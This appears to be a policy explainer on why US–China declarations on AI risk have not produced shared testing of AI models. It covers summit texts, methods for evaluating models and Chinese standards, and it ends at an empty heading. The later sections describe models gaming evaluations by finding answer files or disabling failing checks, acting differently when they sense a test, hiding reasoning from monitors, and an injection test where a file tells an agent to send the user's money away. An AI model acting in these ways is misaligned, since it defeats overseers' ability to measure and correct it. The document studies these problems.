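# Why US–China declarations on AI risk are hard to turn into shared evaluation of AI models

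## What both governments have endorsed on AI risk

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have endorsed several of the same statements about it. Some are declarations that dozens of countries signed at a series of international summits. Others record agreements the two countries' presidents made at meetings, mostly in 2026. In some of these texts, both governments accept that AI carries risks that cross borders. But the two governments do not test advanced AI models together and have no common method for doing so.

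Much of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, draft a contract and explain a chemistry paper, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Because a model's uses are so broad, even its developers cannot list in advance everything it can do. They find out by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. If a model could help an amateur build a weapon, a government would hope to learn this from an evaluation before any amateur discovered it.

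American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI models, so a test method used in only one country would miss a large share of them. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the two countries "two major AI powers" in Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. President Donald Trump has put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

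All the statements are non-binding. Governments endorse them politically, but unlike treaties, they create no duties in international law, so a government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. Governments know this when they approve them. When the EU's member states voted to endorse the statement of the 2025 Paris summit, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) recorded the result as approval of an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The wording also reflects the difference, since parties to a treaty typically write that they "shall" do something, while signatories of the AI declarations "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and often add "as appropriate".

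### The summit declarations

The series began in November 2023, when the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the United States and China among the 28 countries that endorsed it, along with the European Union. It remains the only summit declaration endorsed by both governments that addresses frontier AI by name.

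The signatories traced the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does things its makers did not want and cannot easily stop. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also admitted that the capabilities behind these risks are hard to predict, which is the basic reason for testing models.

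Testing comes up twice in the declaration. The signatories first gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met partly through safety testing and evaluations. They then set an agenda for governments. Under its first heading, countries are to identify risks of shared concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Under the second, they are to build "respective risk-based policies", including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, with a note that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. On this reading, the United States and China agreed in 2023 to study the risks together but leave testing to each country. The signatories also resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier safety, which could in principle have worked on common test methods, but none of them committed to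 making it do so.

A much more concrete text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), followed within a day. It is the British chair's summary of a meeting at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, where a smaller group of leaders discussed government testing. The governments attending were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. Ten AI companies also attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The chair's list of participants includes neither China nor any Chinese company.

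These governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models built in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be in use, where it was safe to do so. They also planned to work towards common test methods and eventually common standards, and to explore lending each other staff. This comes close to shared evaluation practice, in which two parties test models with methods similar enough that each can understand and use the other's results. However, the participants wanted to work with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, but the participants may not have considered its interests aligned. The list of participants doesn't show whether Beijing declined to take part or the hosts never invited it.

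The same eleven participants met again in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that produced three documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains all three. In the leaders' declaration and an annex to it, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the eleven raised the possibility of sharing information about models and jointly creating evaluations and data sets. They also said they aspired to build a network "among key partners". The network took shape later that year as the International Network, a group of government AI testing institutes, mostly from the United States and its allies and partners.

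A wider group of 27 countries and the EU signed the third document, a ministerial statement. They planned to share evaluation data sets and write safety testing guidelines together. They considered a model a severe risk if it could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Before the next summit, they hoped to have proposals for thresholds, the points at which such risks become severe unless someone acts.

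The United States was on all three lists, and China was on none. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement. But the UK government announced at the same summit that 16 AI companies, including Chinese firms, had signed separate safety commitments. Under these, developers would take advice from governments and safety institutes when setting their own thresholds.

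In Paris in February 2025, the two countries reversed positions. China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not, according to the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK (2025). The statement listed safety as one of many aims, alongside openness, inclusion and human rights. The priorities had shifted to goals such as advancing the public interest and closing digital divides between rich and poor countries, both of which appear in the official text on the site of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

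Both governments again endorsed the same declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations behind it when the hosts released it. The official version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, with China at number 15 and the United States at number 89. But the declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "testing" or "frontier". The nearest it comes to evaluation is a mention of "benchmarks", which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, among the contents of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary online collection of technical resources. The signatories "recognize" the development of the Commons but do not promise to use it. Dawn reported that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

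The return of both countries was a step back for testing, since at Bletchley they had at least agreed on what the danger was. For diplomacy in general, it was perhaps progress. Across the six summit texts, every passage in which governments plan to test models together comes from a group without China.

### What the presidents have agreed

The bilateral understandings are shorter than the summit texts. Some are a sentence or two in each government's own summary.

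The earliest joint endorsement dates from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, half a year after officials from the two countries held their first formal AI talks in Geneva. According to the White House, both men agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese summary made the same point. The agreement has little to do with evaluation because it concerns who gives the order, and a government can keep to it without measuring what a model can do. Neither side offered the other any way to check that it was being kept.

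Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Guo told reporters that the two had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Two detailed accounts of the White House fact sheet on the visit, Business Standard's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran deal* and Tekin's (2026) *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China*, list Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but nothing on AI.

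The second meeting, in Washington in September, produced the most definite result so far. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American fact sheet, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI in full. The two countries established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", set the next exchange for no later than November 2026, and agreed to create a channel through which one government could alert the other to a serious AI incident. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this text with the one China's State Council issued a day later and shows that the sentences are almost the same. The close match suggests that negotiators had agreed on the wording beforehand.

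The two governments had settled very little beyond the channel itself, and neither mentioned testing. The American announcement gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of its outcome differ. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott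 Bessent said on CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military uses of AI and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

Neither government has published a text of this military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the two sides would still have to decide which operations count as major. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether it would be enough for a commander to approve an operation as a whole, or whether a person must confirm each strike. Bessent's sentence is consistent with either rule, though the two are very different.

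The Chinese account of Shenzhen is more general. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Global Times mentioned neither guardrails nor military decisions, although the Americans had announced a military agreement. The two versions do not contradict each other, since human control of AI in general would include human control of weapons.

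### One technology, two names and two purposes

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed at the Washington summit to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump objected to the older term, telling reporters that "artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake", according to CBS News. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the White House uses its term for AI in general, so an "SI incident" means an AI incident.

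Chinese officials have not adopted the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that China "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry went on using its own. The state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), refers throughout to an "AI dialogue". The forum therefore has two official titles. This is harmless in itself, but it is a small sign that the two governments may not soon agree on the meaning of harder terms such as "incident" or "severe risk".

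The text each government added around the agreed sentences differs in substance. Foreign minister Wang Yi told Chinese media that the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026), but the American passage on AI contains no such pledge. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and called for the United Nations to take a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In October, Wang went further and proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

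Washington opposes global governance of AI. Within days of the summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes both phrases.

This disagreement need not rule out common tests. Two laboratories can agree on how to measure something without giving anyone power over them. Kratsios also affirmed the American commitment to dialogue in the same statement. Bessent has named subjects for future talks that are familiar to people who test AI models, such as AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are close to the dangers both governments recognised at Bletchley.

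Trump's own comments are a bigger obstacle to shared evaluation. After the September summit he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was talking about AI development as a whole and may not have been thinking of test results, but a government has to share some information to compare evaluations with a rival.

### The texts side by side

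| Text | Endorsed by | Words on testing | Duty, date or named body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | US and China, among 28 countries and the EU | Developers should test; each country develops its own metrics and tools | No duty; next meeting in 2024 |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | US, nine other countries and the EU; not China | Evaluation before and after release; common methods; sharing of results | No duty; UK AI Safety Institute |
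| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU; not China | Possible joint evaluations and data sets | No duty; a planned international network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | US, 26 other countries and the EU; not China | Shared data sets, testing guidelines, risk thresholds | No duty; threshold proposals hoped for before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | China and about 60 other countries; not the US | Safety as a general aim | No duty |
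| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | US and China, among 92 countries and organisations | "Benchmarks" in a voluntary collection | No duty; Trusted AI Commons |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | Both presidents | None | No duty |
| Beijing understanding, May 2026 | Both presidents, by China's account | None | No duty; a dialogue, without a date |
| Washington understanding, September 2026 | Both presidents | None | No duty; a dialogue, next due by November 2026; an incident channel, without a date |
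| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Both presidents, by the American account; China's is more general | None | No duty |

None of the entries in the last column is a legal duty. The texts that both countries endorsed also set no deadline for testing AI models and assign no body to test them. The dates that both governments accepted are for meetings. The only testing institute in the column, Britain's, comes from a statement that China did not join.

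## What shared evaluation of AI models involves

At Bletchley, governments left evaluation metrics and testing tools to each country. Before two of them could use each other's results, they would have to agree on how to test for dangers as well as which ones to test for. An evaluation involves a series of decisions, and changing almost any of them can change the score.

The American and British AI safety institutes published a detailed record of such decisions in late 2024, after testing two models shortly before release. They reported on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). (The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and the British one is the AI Security Institute.) Current models are far more capable than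 either, but testers still face the same decisions.

### From a feared harm to a test

An evaluation of dangerous abilities normally starts from a threat model, which is a statement of who or what could cause which harm with a model, and how. One example is a criminal with little training who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, whereas "cyber risk" is too broad to be a threat model. Two testers need to assume the same kind of attacker, because a model that greatly helps a beginner may be useless to an intelligence service.

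Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Shared evaluation requires agreement on methods as well as topics, and even the United States and its partners have not settled some basic questions of method. When government institutes and companies met in San Diego in December 2025, they left open whether every evaluation needs a threat model, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Some attendees pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk.

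The testers then choose and define an ability that the attacker would need. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for a precise definition before any testing starts. Without one, results can be hard to compare. The American and British cyber tests both measured "cyber capabilities", but they used different scales of difficulty, with no fixed way to convert one into the other. UK AISI divided the field into nine skills, such as finding security flaws and exploiting them, and asked experts to rate each task on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. US AISI used tasks that were already rated by the time the first human team had needed to solve each one in a competition.

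A test can also measure an ability that is only indirectly related to the harm. In biology, US AISI asked the models practical research questions, such as those about DNA sequences and faulty laboratory protocols. It did not test knowledge of biological weapons. To interpret such results in the same way, the two governments must agree that skill in ordinary laboratory work is a fair sign of danger, as well as agreeing on the definition.

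To test cybersecurity skills, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. US AISI took 40 from a public collection called Cybench. UK AISI used 47, including 32 that experts had written privately. Anyone can repeat a test made of public tasks, but if those tasks were in a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memory. Private tasks reduce that problem, but outsiders cannot judge their difficulty or relevance. For a fair comparison, the parties need either the same tasks or separate sets whose difficulty both have checked.

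They also need the same kind of access to the model. The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble using software tools, so the staff adapted their own programs to help it recover from errors. Testers may want safeguards off to see what the model is capable of, or on to see what the public will get. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because one company has compressed it to save money. Testers have the fullest access when they hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they can then run and alter it themselves. Few developers of closed models would give their weights to a foreign government.

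Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. It is probably the hardest step to standardise, because it depends on how hard testers try. When US AISI let the upgraded Claude model write and run small programs, its score on DNA sequence questions rose significantly, while its score on planning molecular cloning did not clearly change. A tester who had not thought to do this would have underestimated the model's ability to answer the DNA sequence questions.

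Too much tuning is also a problem. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, the score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run. Two parties therefore have to agree on how much effort to put into tuning and what records to keep of it. Rivals face a further difficulty, because a technique that brings out a model's best performance in a test can also improve the model in use.

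### How scoring can reverse a verdict

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of single attempts, and two governments have said they will act on any score above 50%.

The first tester gives the model one attempt per task and reports 20%, well below the threshold. The second gives it ten attempts and counts the task as solved if at least one succeeds. The chance of failing a single attempt is 0.8, so the chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The chance of at least one success is therefore

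1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

The second tester reports 89% and calls for action. Both testers are honest, neither has made a mistake, and the model is the same.

Which score is more useful depends on the threat model. The 89% score applies to an attacker who can check whether an attempt has worked and quietly try again, but 20% is more realistic if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. US AISI and UK AISI used the higher kind of score, which they call Pass@N. It measures the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. They reasoned that for many tasks a user can easily tell whether the model has succeeded.

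o1's score on Cybench depended on how attempts were counted. It solved an average of 34.5% of tasks per attempt over ten attempts, and 45% when one success in ten was enough. If there had been a 40% threshold, o1 would have crossed it only under the second method.

The gap is much smaller than the formula might suggest. If o1 had a 34.5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved more than 98% of them within ten attempts. In fact, it solved about a dozen tasks every time and failed 22 every time, so repetition only helped with the few in between. Testers therefore can't use a formula to convert another tester's headline score. They need the results of each attempt at each task, which many published reports don't contain.

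Some tasks also need a grader, because they ask for a written answer rather than something that can be marked right or wrong, such as a hidden string. Testers increasingly use another AI model for this. The parties then have to agree on the grading instructions and check a sample of its grades against human judgement.

A threshold is close to meaningless unless it specifies a type of score, a number of attempts and a rule for uncertainty. The o1 result of 45% had a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a government with a 50% threshold could not be confident that the model was below it. US AISI and UK AISI set no thresholds for either model. They warned that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release.

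### Reporting and acting on a result

Shared evaluation requires deciding what to tell the other side after a test. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the code and every setting. Without these records, another tester may be unable to reproduce a result or explain why theirs differs.

But a full report on an evaluation can show readers how to cause the harm it tests for. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute, which favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold weapons-related and cyber data sets and findings about how to get around a model's safeguards. UK AISI had already withheld more in 2024, when it published none of its biology results for either model. Governments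 that want to compare such tests would need to decide what to share with each other but keep from everyone else.

The last step is acting on the results, for example by delaying a release or strengthening safeguards. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Two governments can compare scores without promising the same response, and this is probably the step where they can most easily differ. But each needs some idea of what the other would do, because a government that expects its rival to use a bad score to justify a trade ban or to criticize it at a press conference has good reason not to share that score.

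### Three degrees of sharing

Governments could cooperate on evaluation to different degrees. The least demanding arrangement is parallel testing with published methods. Each side chooses its own models and tasks, and publishes enough for the other to interpret the results. This requires no permission from the other side. But when results conflict, the two sides can do little about it, because the difference may come from the model, the tasks or a bug in the code.

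Alternatively, the two sides could agree on a common method, covering which ability to test, the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring. Each would then run the tests at home, on its own country's models if it chose. This would make scores comparable without either side handing over a model, but each would still have to trust that the other had followed the method, including by trying hard to elicit the ability.

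In joint testing, both sides run tests on the same model and go through the results together, so they can trace a disagreement to its cause. Joint testing also requires the most openness, since at least one side has to give the other some access to a model or to its testing methods.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel; its example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement. In collaboration, parties pursue shared goals jointly; its example is the testing by the US and UK institutes. By these definitions, countries that test models in parallel are coordinating, and they collaborate when they test jointly. A common testing method involves both, since the parties write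 it together and apply it separately. The Bletchley Declaration is a limited form of coordination, because it does not commit the United States or China even to publish how they test.

### What the US and UK found when they tested together

In what they called joint work, the two institutes mostly ran their own tests on the same models, discussed methods and helped each other interpret the findings. They tested the upgraded Claude model on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and also tested the strength of its safeguards. Their tests of o1 covered the same areas except the safeguards. They had access to each model for a limited period before its release and shared their first findings with its developer.

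The cyber results for o1 show how far two friendly testers' results can diverge. The model scored higher than the upgraded Claude model on the American tasks (45% against 35%), but lower on the easiest group of British tasks (79% against 90%), which require the skills of a technical person without security training. Both institutes allowed ten attempts.

The British gap was within the margin of error, so the two sets of results do not clearly contradict each other. Still, the American figures suggested that o1 was the more capable hacker, and a minister who read only the British ones might have concluded the opposite. The choice of tasks explains part of this difference. Three of the American tasks, all about breaking codes, were solved only by o1, so a collection with less cryptography would have given it a smaller lead.

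Scores also changed between reports. US AISI's figure for the upgraded Claude model on Cybench was 32.5% in the first report and 35% in the second, a difference of one task. UK AISI's figure for the same model on the next level of difficulty went from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. The second report also contains two figures for o1 at that level, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. These discrepancies seem ordinary, but they suggest that small differences between two countries' scores should not carry much weight.

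The United States and the United Kingdom are close allies with a common language, and their institutes shared some software. US AISI ran Cybench with Inspect, a testing program that UK AISI had built. Experts from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, also reviewed transcripts of the models' attempts at the American cyber tasks, and it is hard to imagine Chinese officials working alongside them.

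Even this partnership has depended on the US government's goodwill. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported on a letter from UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September 2026. Later that month, the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

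In October, Britain regained access to AI models before their release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of testing the latest models but said that anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The International Network's joint exercises

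The network planned at Seoul started work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After its San Diego meeting, it took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates it in 2026.

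*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts three published joint exercises. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Anyone could download its weights, so no developer had to grant access. The institutes chose easy, well-known public tests because they wanted to learn about the process of testing together.

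One of these was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read through the model's answers. They traced the differences to the test setup, specifically the length allowed for an answer and the code that extracted the final number. When they aligned those settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

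The second test, SQuAD2.0, checks whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage has no answer. The scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The US score was higher because the American team had written more detailed instructions, asked the model to reason first and spent longer improving its prompts. Nobody had made an error this time, so debugging could not remove the difference. The institutes would have to decide how much help a model should get, and they concluded that the right amount depends on the purpose of the test.

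US AISI also ran a general knowledge test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. In its next exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the network sought better ways to test how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant.

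The United States was also missing from the third exercise, whose results the network published in July 2025. It tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by the United Kingdom on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

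For the fraud and leakage strand, the teams assembled 158 tasks from seven public data sets and a new one from Kenya. They tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one on these tasks, and both human annotators and two other models judged the results. The tasks were in English and eight other languages, including Mandarin Chinese, although no Chinese institute took part.

Much of the work went into deciding what counts as safe. If a user asks an agent to find a fake passport, the agent passes by refusing. In other tasks, the user's request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent fails if it obeys that instruction or refuses the user's request. Counting every refusal as safe would have given higher marks to an overcautious model. The teams also had to discuss which parts of the software tools to translate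 and which to leave in English, because changing the language can alter the test.

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to writing tasks, but there is no record that it ran any models. They argue that taking part in an evaluation does not bring control over it. Smaller members may accept that in return for experience. The United States and China would each presumably want to help write the rules and to run the tests itself, so the network's arrangement is a poor template for them.

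Since the third exercise, the network has moved from joint testing towards a common method that each evaluator applies separately. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed the practice guide on automated evaluations, and they plan to work on agents next. The method is still loose. The guide covers existing tests that a computer can grade, most of which measure capability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a real task. A government would learn most about many of the dangers named at Bletchley from these omitted evaluations.

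### Why the science is unsettled within a single country

The science of evaluating AI models is unfinished, so governments have no settled methods to agree on. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, asked for comments on its draft guide in early 2026, it acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Evaluation is hard partly because models find ways to score well without doing the task. They may look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or disable a check they are failing. Testers can cut off internet access and search the logs for cheating, but they can only guard against tricks they have thought of.

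Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Testers can report when a model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like an evaluation. The International Network cautions that a model may notice without writing so, and researchers do not yet know how to measure this unspoken awareness. The problem has grown with newer models. In its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model recognised it was being evaluated. If models behave better during tests, two countries could use identical methods, get identical scores and both be wrong about how the models will behave after release.

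Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but this is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning reveals when asked to do so. The institute does not think any other method can fully replace monitoring written reasoning yet.

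## How the two governments define AI risk

The US and Chinese governments discuss the dangers of AI with different vocabularies. English distinguishes safety, which mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen faults, from security, which mostly concerns deliberate attacks and abuse, while Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both.

Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety" for the same Chinese word. China's current national standard for generative AI is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its drafters gave it an English title that begins "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published a full translation, changed "security" to "safety" because the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen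 problems, but either translation is defensible.

If the two presidents signed a pledge to "cooperate on testing AI models for safety", the Chinese version would use the word *anquan* for "safety". American officials would probably think of models that malfunction or escape control. Chinese officials could also include data leaks, hacking and writing that threatens the Communist Party, because Chinese AI standards treat all of these as *anquan*. Both sides would be reading their own text correctly, and they might not notice the difference until their testers started writing test questions.

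American usage has also changed. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed its AI testing institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". A year later the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes them as placing the subject firmly within national security. These changes bring the American vocabulary closer to one meaning of *anquan*, but the two governments still have different threats in mind.

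### What Chinese tests measure

Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have to file their services with regulators and submit a safety assessment. The technical requirements come from a standards committee, TC260, which published a first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on it and took effect on 1 November 2025.

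Both versions list 31 types of risk in the same five groups. Eight types are violations of "socialist core values". The first listed is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and others include separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Nine types concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

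To test a model for the 31 risks, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each type of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks.

A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to discuss it in a way that the assessors find acceptable.

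These pass marks suit a regulator who wants most of a service's output to be acceptable, but they would work badly for rare, extreme harms. If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those 50. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else acceptably would score 97.5% and pass easily. The refusal test would usually miss the problem too. If 20 of its 500 questions were on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and a model can fail 15 and still pass. In 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes counted a dangerous task as solved if the model managed it once in ten attempts.

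The 2024 version mentioned extreme risks in one clause. TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no questions or pass mark to this clause. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the drafters removed the reference to chemical and biological weapons from a later draft. None of the 31 risk types in the 2025 standard is a dangerous ability of this kind.

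In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the framework. Framework 2.0 warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also discusses people losing control of advanced systems and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

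The framework is non-binding guidance. Its drafters proposed grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, application and scale, and called for a system of safety assessment. Such guidance can quickly become a standard in China. TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the grading scheme ten days after the framework's release. Still, Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. They also judged that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

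Since 1 January 2026, China's amended Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not specify which abilities to test for or what result would be unacceptable.

### What American testers look for

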